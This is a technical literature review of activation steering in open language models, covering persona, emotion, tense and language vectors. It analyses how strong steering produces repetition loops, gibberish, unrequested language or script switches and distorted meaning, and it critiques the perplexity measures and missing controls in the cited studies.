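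In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the effect of direction. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B Instruct with difference-of-means vectors for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning chronically helpless. Each vector was the model's mean activation under instructions to show the trait minus its mean activation under instructions to avoid it. GPT-4.1-mini scored the steered answers separately for the trait and for coherence.

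Amplifying a trait damaged coherence at lower strengths than suppressing it, and coherence fell more steeply. This held for all six personas in both models. Suppression also made the text incoherent at high enough strengths.

Izawa and colleagues suggest that amplification pushes a model towards text it rarely writes, while suppression moves it towards its usual neutral manner. Adding a vector and subtracting it move an activation equally far, so the size of the push can't be all that matters. The off-distribution hypothesis could still hold if breakdown depends on how far the activation ends up outside its usual range. Suppose ordinary activations range from −6 to 1 along the "evil" direction, and the current one is at 0. A push of +4 takes it well outside this range, but a push of −4 leaves it inside. Suppression would have to go beyond −6 to leave the range. Measuring the actual range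 for each persona would test this, and might predict the strength at which each direction fails.

Even at strengths where free answers collapsed, the models' scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell by no more than 0.5 per cent, except with the hallucinating persona. The models evidently still had the knowledge. The result also fits the idea that much of the damage builds up as the model writes, because a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which is too short for a loop to develop.

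The subject of the vector matters as well as its direction. *Beyond Multiple Choice* found that the quality of summaries declined in two stages as steering got stronger. The models first invented facts that suited the target, more often when the target was a sentiment than when it was a reading level. At higher strengths, they repeated words closely associated with the vector. This repetition is consistent with steering forcing the loop, but the loop could also maintain itself, because steering would still influence which phrase gets repeated first.

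Steering towards toxicity did the most damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the quality of the summaries dropped sharply once the strength exceeded 1, but toxic language appeared only at strengths of 2 and above. At high strengths, the model often repeated abusive words in loops. With sentiment steering, the summaries stayed close to the reference versions at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. The toxicity vector may be longer than the sentiment vector, which could explain part of the difference, since the same strength would then change the model's activations more.

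*Beyond Multiple Choice* attributes the toxicity result to safety training, which teaches the model to avoid toxic text. Steering then has to be strong enough to overcome the model's strong preference for other words, and at that strength it may also override everything else that shapes the output. Combining steering with a prompt that asked for toxic language produced toxic summaries without a complete breakdown, which fits this explanation. Presumably the prompt had already made toxic words more likely, so weaker steering was enough.

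Izawa and colleagues steered the output of just three attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) instead of adding a vector to the residual stream, and got the desired persona with much less loss of coherence. So a model can play an extreme persona and still write properly. They argue that a vector taken from the residual stream also contains material unrelated to the persona, and that strong steering amplifies this material along with the trait.

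## Emotion steering in nine small models: loops, broken grammar and stray Chinese

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine open models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters towards emotions such as calm, hostility and desperation. Anthropic had already found 171 emotion directions in Claude, and Jeong wanted to know whether small models contain anything similar. Steering changed the mood of the text in all nine models, but at high strengths some repeated a word, others wrote nonsense, and the Qwen models mixed Chinese words into their output.

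Jeong concludes that how a model fails depends on its architecture, not its size. The main evidence is perplexity, which falls when a model loops and rises when it writes nonsense.

### Small pushes that add up

Jeong made emotion vectors in two ways. In the first, the model wrote ten stories for each emotion, and the vector was its average activation at the middle layer minus the average for neutral text. In the second, the model only read three prepared passages per emotion. The steering vectors were probably made the second way, because the documentation of the steering tool, *Neural MRI Scanner*, describes that method. Hao and colleagues found that vectors kept improving up to about 80 examples, so vectors made from three texts probably contain a lot besides the emotion.

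The vectors also overlapped heavily. With the passages, the average cosine between two emotion vectors was 0.6 to 0.67, and "happy" and "sad" did not point in opposite directions in any model. If twenty vectors of length one have an average cosine of 0.6, their mean has a length of nearly 0.8. Steering towards any emotion therefore mostly added this shared component, which may have disrupted the text without making it happier or angrier. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found an ordering from negative to positive emotions in Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, but it looked at how the vectors differ, which leaves out whatever they share.

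Jeong used strengths from 0.005 to 0.05 of the activation's length. These are small next to the 0.5 or so that Louapre needed to get the Eiffel Tower into his model's answers, but Jeong added the vector at every layer, and the additions accumulate in the residual stream. If activation length grows in proportion to the layer number, as it roughly does in Llama 3.1 8B, then 28 additions at 0.05 push Llama 3.2 3B by a total of about 0.7 times the activation's length at the last layer. For GPT-2, which has only 12 layers, the total would be about 0.3.

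*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that the total steering strength across layers matters. With some ways of choosing layers, perplexity rose steeply once the researchers steered three or more layers at a constant strength each. It stayed flat when they lowered the strength per layer to keep the total roughly the same.

### One number for two opposite failures

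The table compares the perplexity of the models' greedily decoded output at the lowest and highest strengths. Jeong calls coherent change "surgical" and incoherent text "explosive".

| Model | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Ratio | Jeong's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 29.8 | 52.1 | 1.7 | Coherent change |
| Gemma 2 2B Base | 29.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 | Coherent change |
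| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 47.5 | 41.4 | 0.9 | Coherent change |
| Gemma 3 1B Base | 39.8 | 25.1 | 0.6 | Repetition |
| Gemma 3 1B Instruct | 60.5 | 19.6 | 0.3 | Repetition |
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | 125 | Incoherent text |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 28.7 | 1,252.9 | 44 | Incoherent text |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Base | 78.8 | 958.8 | 12 | Incoherent text |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 40.8 | 958.8 | 24 | Incoherent text |

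Gemma 3 1B got stuck on phrases like "contentment contentment", which have low perplexity because they are easy to predict. Llama 3.2 3B Base instead produced text that was hard to predict. Its perplexity of 1,869.8 means that a typical token had a probability of about 1 in 1,900.

Perplexity is based on an average, so loops, which lower it, can cancel out gibberish, which raises it. Suppose a reply loops for half its length, at a perplexity of 2, and is gibberish for the other half, at a perplexity of 450. The whole reply has a perplexity of √(2 × 450) = 30, almost exactly what GPT-2 scored under mild steering.

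*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) tested whether steering could leave a hidden watermark in text. Steering Qwen3-1.7B towards formal language at a relative strength of 0.6 raised perplexity by only 15 per cent, yet one reply in ten collapsed into a loop, such as a long run of "singular and singularly singular". The steered model scored its own text, which might have understated the rise in perplexity, but scoring with Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar rise of 13 per cent.

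Low perplexity can also come from bland or simple text, not only from loops. At lower strengths, steering the same Qwen model towards formal or complex language reduced perplexity by 10 to 28 per cent, which Pletenev attributes to blander, more generic phrasing. In a small set of examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text and a well-formed but very simple one had the lowest perplexity, while a grammatical text that used the word "carrot" in an odd place had the highest. Gemma 2 2B Instruct's perplexity fell slightly under steering. Jeong suggests that the model may have become more coherent, but plainer prose would explain the fall equally well.

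*Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports that loops also lower perplexity without steering. To catch loops that perplexity misses, Pletenev also counts repeats, and rejects a setting if more than 5 per cent of replies are either empty or repetitive, meaning that fewer than half of their four-word sequences are unique.

Another solution is to measure how well the steered model predicts a fixed text that it didn't write. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) does this with WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Tripling the strength of one vector raised the model's perplexity on the articles from 8 to 276. A model stuck on "contentment" would score badly on this test, since the articles rarely contain the word. But a model that writes perfectly well about the steered topic can also score badly, because the test measures damage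 to prediction rather than the quality of the model's own output.

### Does the architecture decide?

No perplexity threshold separates the coherent models from the repetitive ones. Jeong classes the two Gemma 3 models as repetitive, with perplexity ratios of 0.3 and 0.6, but classes Gemma 2 2B Base as coherent, with a ratio of 0.2 and the lowest final perplexity in the table, 5.0. Jeong must have distinguished these cases by reading the output, but the paper gives no sample of what Gemma 2 2B Base wrote at 0.05.

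The fall from 29.8 to 5.0 is also much larger than the 28 per cent fall that Pletenev attributed to bland phrasing. The model may have been looping, copying its prompt or reciting a text that the scoring model could easily predict. Counting repeated sequences would show whether it was looping. If it was, one of the three "coherent" models belongs in another group, and the two versions of Gemma 2 behave differently.

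Both Qwen models have a perplexity of 958.8 at 0.05. If strong steering drove both to write the same text, the scoring model would have given both the same value. If the texts differed, a match to four digits is unlikely, and one of the numbers may be a copying error. The models' ratios, 12 and 24, differ only because their perplexities at 0.005 differ. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B Base also share a value, 29.8, but nine scores fall between 15 and 80, so that could be a coincidence.

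It is also unclear what 958.8 measures. The paper doesn't name the scoring model or say how many texts it scored, and elsewhere it gives a perplexity above 2,400 for Qwen output containing Chinese. A scoring model trained mostly on English would give Chinese characters very low probabilities, even in a sensible phrase. Suppose an English text has a perplexity of 40, and steering replaces one token in five with a Chinese token that the scoring model gives a probability of 1 in 100 million. The perplexity rises to about 760, although four-fifths of the text is unchanged. Some of Qwen's apparent incoherence may therefore be language drift.

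Jeong reasonably argues that model size doesn't explain the failures. In order of size, the results are coherent, repetitive, incoherent, coherent and incoherent, which isn't a simple trend. Jeong also attributes the loops to the limited capacity of 1-billion-parameter models, but this is hard to reconcile with GPT-2, a much smaller model, staying coherent. The lack of a simple trend with size doesn't show that architecture is responsible, though, because each family appears at only one size and the families also differ in their training data, vocabulary and number of layers.

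Other experiments show that one model can fail in both ways. Qwen3-1.7B looped when Pletenev steered it towards formality, but with a random vector at a relative strength of 0.4, its perplexity rose by a factor of 5,834. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.2 3B Base, listed as incoherent in the table, looped on "I. Not. I. Not." The vector, the prompt and the steering method clearly affect which failure appears, though some architectures may be more prone to one than the other.

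The same nominal strength may also have been a much bigger push in some models than in others. In Gemma 3 1B Instruct, the activations for unrelated factual sentences pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.988. The part that differed between sentences was only about 11 per cent of the activation's length. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, where the average cosine was 0.686, it was about 56 per cent. A single push of 0.05 is therefore nearly half the size of that part in Gemma 3, but less than a tenth of it in Llama.

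This suggests that the regimes could be stages of the same process. In the strong-steering limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed, greedy decoding produces a perfect loop, often on a word for the steered concept. "Contentment contentment" looks like such a loop, and Gemma 3 may have been closer to the limit at 0.05 than Llama was. If so, Llama's perplexity should peak as steering gets stronger, then fall as the output turns into a loop. Jeong stopped at 0.05, so we can't tell from the data whether this happens.

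### Chinese words and emoji

From a strength of 0.03, emotion steering made the Qwen 2.5 models produce Chinese words that nobody had asked for. Jeong gives three examples.

| Steered emotion | Chinese words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | zhǎo le | searched, found |
| Hostile | rùqīn | invade |
| Happy | zhōngyú yínglái le | finally arrived |

None of these is the Chinese word for the emotion itself. "Desperate", for example, would be juéwàng. Jeong concludes that the vectors encode the experience of an emotion, such as the searching that goes with desperation, and not just the word for it.

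A simpler explanation is that the vectors came from stories or passages about emotions. A story about a desperate person probably describes a lot of searching, so a vector built from such stories should favour words for searching in any language. There is no comparison with the steered English text. If that text also described actions and rarely named the emotion, the Chinese words would not be new evidence about what the vectors encode.

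"Searched" is also only loosely related to desperation, and could fit curiosity or hope just as well. Someone could test the connection by showing Chinese speakers all the stray words and asking them to guess which emotion produced each one. Steering with random vectors would show how often Chinese appears without an emotion vector.

The switch to Chinese has at least two plausible causes. One is that the vector represents an emotion without specifying a language. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) reviews evidence that the middle layers of language models are relatively language-neutral, and that activating neurons for a concept in one language can make a model write about it in another. An emotion vector from the middle layer could therefore raise the logits of both English and Chinese words, and the model would sometimes output a Chinese one.

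The other possible cause is that a disturbed model falls back on a language that was common in its training data. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) studied models after researchers had used English-only data to make them forget certain information. Qwen2 then answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question, while Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English, didn't switch. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), steering the formality of text in nine languages changed the language of about 10 per cent of the replies, nearly always to English. The language a model switches to seems to depend on the model and not on the concept being steered.

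The two causes can work together, and we can't tell them apart just because the Chinese words relate to the steered emotion. If Qwen fell back on Chinese while writing about desperation, the Chinese words would be about desperation too. Steering with random vectors would help here as well, because if Chinese is a fallback, it should still appear.

Greedy decoding doesn't prevent such switches, because a token in the wrong language can have the highest logit. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B without steering, on texts chosen to provoke language mix-ups. Where a token in the wrong language was among the candidates, it was the most probable token 57 per cent of the time. But a token in the right language was nearly always among the top three, so modest steering could shift the choice towards either language. Steering can also be used to change the language deliberately, as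 in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026).

Jeong warns that safety filters built for one language could miss harmful output in another. This is a sensible concern for anyone who filters only English, although a few stray words don't amount to a harmful answer. Both the base and instruct versions of Qwen produced Chinese, so chat training didn't prevent it. Jeong treats the differences between the two versions as preliminary because the comparison covers only one model family and four emotions.

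Gemma 3 1B Instruct produced emoji when steered towards happiness, while its base version did not. Emoji are ordinary tokens to a language model, although Jeong describes this as a change of modality. People put emoji in cheerful messages, and chat training probably made them more likely in replies, so a happiness vector would raise their logits along with those of happy words.

When Jeong steered the same model away from calm, it produced the made-up word "hostous", which looks like a blend of "hostile" and the ending of words such as "furious". The model may have started to write "hostile" and then picked the wrong token for the ending.

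### Broken words, broken sentences and wrong meanings

"Hostous" is only mildly malformed. Laurent and colleagues found much worse damage to words when they steered three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters towards positive or negative sentiment in 11 languages. Their vectors were differences of means, computed from lists of positive and negative words. After the prompt "He turned on his computer", Llama 3.2 3B wrote "TheLG-HeCJHG-4HEL-200D-Question-Question-". Qwen3-4B continued an Indonesian sentence about an alarm clock with a mixture of "ordered of of of" and fragments such as "bonitnakne".

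In both cases, the researchers had steered every entry of the activations at five layers. They got more readable text by changing only the entries that helped a classifier tell positive words from negative ones. With the English word list, this still failed for Javanese at the highest strength, and Qwen3-4B wrote "Nak Dak Dakakakak".

Javanese words may break more easily because the models split them into more pieces. The test prompts averaged 8.5 tokens in English and 14.4 in Javanese with Llama's vocabulary, so Javanese gave the model more chances to choose a wrong token. Laurent and colleagues instead argue that the English vector, which was several times as long as one built from Javanese words, pushed Javanese text far outside its natural range. This is plausible, but the length of such a vector measures the distance between positive and negative words, not how widely Javanese activations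 normally vary.

The Llama output "I. Not. I. Not." shows a different kind of damage, in which the words are spelled correctly but don't form sentences. The reply was to a Javanese prompt and began in Indonesian with "Itu makan. Bukan." before switching to English. "Bukan" means "not", so the model seems to have kept the meaning while changing language, much as Qwen did with its Chinese words. The reply combines broken sentence structure, language drift and a loop.

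In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the verb forms of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, for example from present to past tense. They checked for broken sentences automatically, counting an output as degenerate if it had no verb or was too repetitive. The timing of the steering mattered as well as its strength. When Llama had to repeat "It is snowing", steering just before the verb gave "It was snowing", as intended. Steering throughout the reply gave "It was a day", which has the right tense but doesn't mention snow.

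The check for degenerate output misses this kind of error, because the sentence has a verb and no loop. In another case, the model had to repeat "He has thought about this", and past-tense steering produced "He had not thought about anything else", which is grammatical but has a different meaning.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, describe a longer example of damaged meaning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a system prompt that required the present tense and a user message that required the past tense and asked for ways to save money. They steered the model towards following the system prompt. At a strength of 5, the model began, "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money", and went on to list other things the user would be unable to do, such as cooking meals from scratch or going on holiday.

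The reply is grammatical, but it is in the future tense, which neither instruction required, and it does not give the user the help they wanted. The automatic check counted it as obeying the system prompt because it looked mainly for past-tense verbs and classed replies without them as present tense. In another setting, the raw compliance rate was 27.6 per cent, about twice the unsteered rate, although 98.3 per cent of the replies were loops. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore measured compliance only among replies that passed a quality filter. Compliance among these replies rose from 13 per cent to a peak of 53 per cent at a steering strength of 7, and repetition became severe at 10.

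In that study, steering distorted the meaning of one reply at half the strength that caused severe repetition. An example with invented numbers shows why meaning might generally fail before grammar, and grammar before spelling. Suppose the model's preferred content word leads its nearest rival by 2 logits, the right grammatical kind of word leads by 6, and the correct next piece of a half-written word leads by 12. Steering that adds 4 logits to the rivals changes only the meaning. Adding 8 also breaks the grammar, and adding more than 12 also breaks the spelling. Real leads vary from token to token, so the stages would overlap, and a rare word like "hostous" could go wrong early.

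Scoring spelling, sentence structure and accuracy separately at a range of steering strengths would test this order. Perplexity alone wouldn't be enough, because it barely rises when a sentence is fluent but wrong.

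## Steering the choice of language in Qwen and Llama

The stray Chinese words that emotion steering produced in Qwen 2.5 could have come from the vector itself, from damage to the model, or from concepts that Chinese and English share. Experiments that steer language on purpose help separate these explanations. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Arnav Srivastav (2026) looked for a direction that controls the choice between two languages in Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Srivastav added this direction, removed it, and compared it with random vectors of the same length, generating 1.26 million texts.

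### Finding the direction

Srivastav first recorded activations at every layer on 20,000 pairs of translated sentences from United Nations documents, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions, called components, along which they varied most. The largest components may not be related to language, since sentences also differ in length and subject. Srivastav therefore kept the top 150 and chose the one with the highest Cohen's d, which is the distance between the two languages' averages divided by the typical spread within each language. For example, if English sentences average −2 on a component and Chinese sentences average +2, with a spread of 1, then d is 4. If the averages were 10 apart but the spread was 20, d would be only 0.5.

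Choosing the component this way probably matters a lot. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language steering in 32 languages, tested a PCA method that used the 20 largest components of a single language's activations, whether or not they distinguished it from other languages. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this method averaged 15 out of 100, compared with 85 for a difference of means and 68 for asking for the language in the prompt.

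To steer, Srivastav used

h ← h + αΔd

where d is the chosen direction, with length one, and Δ is the distance between the two languages' averages along it. A strength of 1 therefore moves a typical English activation to where Chinese activations usually lie on this direction, and a strength of 3 overshoots by twice the gap. To remove the direction, Srivastav used

h ← h − ((h − μ) · d) d

where μ is the average activation over both languages. This sets the activation's position along d to the overall average and changes nothing else.

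### Language direction against random vectors

The table gives the share of Chinese characters in Qwen's output when Srivastav steered at layer 18 of 24. The random vectors had the same length as the language vectors.

| Prompts | No steering | Language direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, steered towards Chinese | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese, steered towards English | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |

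The unsteered Chinese replies score below 1, presumably because they contain numbers and foreign names. A random vector pushes the activation equally far, but almost perpendicular to the language direction. This barely changed Qwen's language, so a push of this size is not enough on its own to make Qwen switch languages, and the direction must be responsible.

The settings that gave fluent Chinese had relative strengths of only about 0.1 to 0.4, a little below the roughly 0.5 that the Eiffel Tower Llama needed. The *CLaS-Bench* results fit this range if we assume that its activations were as long as those Louapre measured in the same Llama model. A vector of length 1 was enough at early layers, and length 5 worked best around layer 20. Length 1 at layer 4 and length 5 at layer 20 both give a relative strength of 0.25. Length 5 at layer 4 would give 1.25, and strong steering at early layers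 did severely damage coherence.

English and Chinese differ in script as well as language, so Srivastav repeated the experiment with English and Spanish. Steering Qwen at layer 17 again changed the language completely, according to an automatic language classifier. The best layers depended on the language pair. Steering from English to Chinese worked well at layers 17 to 23 but met strong resistance at layer 12, while English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. Srivastav hypothesizes that layer 12 is where Qwen moves from language-neutral meaning to the wording of a particular language, but Llama showed no such bottleneck.

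Srivastav describes the steered replies as fluent and faithful in meaning, but some of the published samples are neither. One Chinese prompt was about the Nobel committee's attempts to reach Bob Dylan after he won the 2016 literature prize. The model correctly answered in Chinese that he had won when it was not steered, but when it was steered into English at layer 18, it wrote that he "was never awarded the 2016 Nobel Prize". Models this small make many factual errors anyway, so we would need error counts with and without steering to know whether steering was the cause.

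Other samples mixed two languages. At layer 12, the reply about Dylan began in Chinese and changed to English right after his name. A Spanish reply steered towards English opened with "La statement you provided", and an English reply steered towards Spanish began with "Esper", a misspelling of "Espero" ("I hope").

### Why the last layer is fragile

Srivastav recommends steering Qwen at layers 17 to 23 and calls layer 24, the last, a trap because its output collapses into repetition. Yet the paper's table of representative high-quality settings includes layer 24 at a strength of 0.5. At that setting the output was 98 per cent Chinese, and the sample text is ordinary Chinese. The repetition rate was 0.036, slightly lower than the 0.043 for layer 17 at a strength of 3.

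The results probably differ because of steering strength. Srivastav tested strengths up to 30, but at the last layer half the gap between the languages was enough to switch languages. No later layer can adjust to a vector added here, so a stronger vector mostly widens the lead of the tokens the direction favours most, until the model repeats them. Layer 24 seems to have a narrow range of usable strengths, and "degenerate" accurately describes its output only above that range.

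Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) report a different result in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They steered four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters from English into other languages, and scores at the latest layer they tested were close to zero at every strength. However, they scaled every vector to length one and tried the same strengths at all layers, while the natural distance between languages grows sharply with depth. A strength that covers the whole distance at an early layer may cover only a small part of it at a late one. Srivastav avoids this problem by setting strengths as multiples of the distance.

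Late steering can also go wrong when its purpose is to keep a model in one language. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, gave Llama 3.2 1B texts that began in English and changed language halfway through. They wanted the model to continue in English, so they altered the language component of its activations at the last two layers:

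h ← h + s ((h − h̄) · v) v

Here v is the largest principal component of activations from translated sentences, h̄ is the average of those activations, and s is the steering strength. Setting s to −1 removes the language component. The best values of s for Llama were between −3.5 and −5, which reverse the component and make it 2.5 to 4 times its original size.

This worked well by the researchers' main measure of language mixing. For texts that changed from English to Russian, the mixing score of the continuation fell from 0.59 to 0.02, the same as for texts entirely in English. But one steered continuation was "first year of the first year of the first year", which gets a perfect score because it contains no Russian. Goncharov and colleagues report that small changes in s could take the model from fluent text that still mixed languages to this kind of repetition, and that choosing s by the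 mixing score alone favoured the strongest steering.

The safe range is probably narrow here because the method acts on the last two layers, where Srivastav also found the most repetition. Measures of language mixing, like perplexity, need to be reported with a repetition count.

### When the language signal is missing

Srivastav also removed the language direction from Qwen's activations while it replied to Chinese prompts. Removing it at early and middle layers had no effect, but removing it at layer 24 cut the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176, and the replies became mostly English. In Llama, removing the direction at the last layer cut the share from 0.934 to 0.26. Srivastav concludes that the models default to English and need an active signal to keep writing Chinese.

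Removing language information at an early layer may fail because the information is spread over many directions, so later layers can restore what was removed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence of this spread. They removed up to 100 language-related directions from the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and new classifiers trained on what was left could still tell 11 languages apart with more than 99.7 per cent accuracy.

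The researchers also edited Qwen2.5-7B while it solved maths problems. Without any edit, 99.8 per cent of its answers were in the right language. Completely removing one language direction lowered this to 99.3 per cent, and partly removing ten directions lowered it to 80.6 per cent. *When Less Language is More* (2025) likewise reports that models defaulted to English more often as the researchers removed more language components.

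Srivastav's result at the last layer is weaker evidence for an English default than it seems. The removal formula moves an activation to the average of the two languages, which is the midpoint between them when both contribute equally. For a typical Chinese activation, this is the same as steering towards English with a strength of 0.5. Steering English prompts towards Chinese with the same strength at layer 24 produced 98 per cent Chinese, while removal at that layer made Chinese prompts produce mostly English, even though both interventions apparently move activations to the same point on the language direction.

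If the model defaulted to English whenever the signal was neutral, its responses to English prompts should have stayed in English. One possible explanation is that activations during a chat may differ from those for the United Nations sentences, so the supposed midpoint may not be neutral. Applying the removal formula to English prompts would be a useful check. If the model responded in Chinese, the formula would be switching languages rather than revealing a default.

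Experiments that switch off parts of the model avoid this problem with the midpoint. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with questions about the colours of shapes. Zeroing the 16 attention heads that mattered most for language switched the answer to English in 63 per cent of runs, while zeroing random heads never did. These heads were necessary to keep answers in German and French, but another part of the model also helped keep answers in Chinese.

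Languages other than English can also appear. *Translation Heads* (2026) had Gemma 3 12B translate from English to French, and removed 1 per cent of its attention heads, chosen for their role in setting the output language. The model then mixed French with English or other languages, but kept the meaning. Removing an equal number of heads that carried the meaning left the output in French, but with parts of the content missing.

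### Choosing a script

A model can also change script without changing language, because people write languages such as Hindi in both Latin letters and a native script. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that controls this choice in Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Their vector was the difference between the mean activations for sentences in the native script and for the same sentences in Latin letters, and they added it at every layer. Moderate steering usually changed the script of Hindi and Arabic replies and largely kept their meaning.

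They then combined the Hindi and Arabic vectors and tested the result on other languages. Steering towards Latin letters turned most non-Latin scripts, including Cyrillic, Greek and Thai, into Latin. Steering away from Latin letters sometimes turned Polish into Cyrillic, Indonesian into Thai script and French into Arabic script. The vector seems to encode only "not Latin", leaving other factors to determine the replacement script. Thai script in the output therefore doesn't show that the vector pointed towards Thai.

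Gurgurov and colleagues traced much of the control over script in Llama 3.1 8B to a few attention heads in the later layers. They gave the model Hindi prompts in Latin letters and replaced the output of five heads with what those heads produce for the same prompt in Devanagari, the native script. When they did this at every token, all the replies changed to Devanagari. Replacing the output only at the first token changed 36 per cent, so most replies needed the replacement to continue after that. Replacing the output of five random heads changed none.

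Zeroing the ten most important heads turned 20 per cent of native-script replies into Latin letters but never turned Latin replies into the native script. This supports the idea of a default, though the effect was modest. The removal experiment at Qwen's last layer needs the same comparison in both directions.

Steering into the native script was easier than steering into Latin letters, even though Latin appears to be the default. Gurgurov and colleagues found that a few heads strongly promote native scripts, while many parts of the model each contribute a little to Latin output. A vector can easily imitate a strong signal from a few heads. Latin is what remains when that signal is absent, so it need not be the easiest target for steering. When steering between whole languages rather than scripts, Srivastav found English the easier target.

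Script also complicates the search for a language direction. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), Hindi in Devanagari and the same Hindi in Latin letters activated almost entirely different sets of language-related neurons in Llama 3.2 1B. A direction from English to Chinese is therefore likely to combine language with script, so Srivastav's Spanish experiment is better evidence that a direction can control language alone.

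### Three routes to language drift

These experiments make it possible to say what each explanation for an unrequested change of language predicts.

| Explanation | Where the output drifts | Random vector of equal length | Steering vector with its language component taken out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steering vector contains a language component | Towards the language or script the component favours | Little drift | Drift stops |
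| Damage removes the signal that maintains the current language | Towards the model's default, usually English | Similar drift | Drift continues |
| The steered concept is shared across languages | To words for the concept in whichever language scores highest | No drift towards such words | Drift continues |

A steering vector meant for something else could contain a language component by accident, for example if the texts for and against the target behaviour differ in language. Srivastav's steering shows that such a component can change the output language at a relative strength of 0.1 to 0.4. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar found that even vectors for the same topic differ partly according to the language of the texts used to make them.

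Even a small component can matter when steering is strong. Suppose a vector for sadness has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction from English to Chinese. At a relative strength of 0.5, it moves the activation along that direction by 5 per cent of the activation's length. At a relative strength of 2, it moves it by 20 per cent, which is within the range where Srivastav changed the language. This explanation predicts that drift appears only once steering is strong enough, and that reversing the vector moves the activation the opposite way along the language direction.

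Kang and colleagues measured how much language vectors overlap with behaviour vectors for complying with harmful requests and for giving short answers. The cosines were close to zero at nearly all depths, so most behaviour vectors probably don't have a large language component. They didn't measure emotion vectors, and the vectors that make Qwen produce stray Chinese would need a separate check.

**A lost language signal.** The experiments with attention heads show that English or Latin letters can return when researchers deliberately remove the signal for another language or script. This would explain drift under ordinary steering only if general damage also removes that signal. Srivastav tested this with random vectors, which lowered the share of Chinese characters in Qwen only from 0.890 to 0.866. In Llama's late layers, random vectors caused partial language drift, which Srivastav attributes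 to the model's smaller size. General damage may therefore be enough to cause drift in a fragile model, or at higher strengths than the ones that left Qwen's language intact.

This explanation doesn't easily account for Chinese words in English text if English is the default language. But the default may differ between models or depend on the kind of damage, since Qwen2 answered mostly in Chinese after researchers made it forget information.

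Schut and colleagues examined four larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to activations at an intermediate layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When the models wrote in languages other than English, the English equivalents of nouns and verbs often appeared first in the middle layers, but those of words such as "the" and "and" usually did not. In Chinese text, the English equivalent appeared first for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41 per cent in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on many more languages.

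Steering vectors also work across languages, as we would expect if languages share concepts within the model. In Schut and colleagues' tests, topic vectors made from English sentences worked better than those made from sentences in the output language. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) found that directions from one language made output in other languages more figurative in 23 of 24 averages across models and languages.

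If steering raises a concept's score in several languages at once, the wrong language should appear mostly at nouns and verbs, and the stray words should be related to the concept. Qwen's Chinese words under emotion steering broadly fit this. But logit lens results suggest that stray English in Chinese text should be more common than stray Chinese in English text. Schut and colleagues didn't test a Qwen model, and Qwen may favour Chinese more in its middle layers than the models they tested. Applying the logit lens to Qwen during emotion steering could show whether the Chinese word already scores higher than the English one in those layers.

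Srivastav's random vectors come close to the control that the emotion experiment lacked. With them, replies to English prompts contained only 2.7 per cent Chinese characters, so steering Qwen 3.5 with a vector that has no concept or language component rarely produces Chinese. This is evidence against general damage as the cause of the stray words, but it is weak because Jeong steered an older Qwen at every layer, while Srivastav steered one layer at a time.

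The preceding text probably affects how far any language drift goes. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found SAE features that respond to a single language. In Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish feature was hardly active on a French or Korean noun alone, but became more active when the noun followed Spanish text. A few Chinese words could therefore strengthen the signal for more Chinese, while a long English text would move the model back towards English.

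*LangFIR* (2026) reports a strong pull of this kind when a prompt contained a long English passage and asked for an answer in another language. Without steering, the model nearly always answered in English. This pull may be why Qwen's Chinese appeared as isolated words in English text, regardless of what caused the first Chinese word.

To decide between the explanations, a researcher could take a vector that reliably produces stray words, subtract its component along the language direction, and rescale it to its original length. If the stray words disappear, the language component was responsible. If they remain, steering with a random vector of the same length would show whether damage alone can produce them. Punglia and colleagues found language information spread over many directions, so subtracting several would be safer than subtracting one, which may miss part of it.

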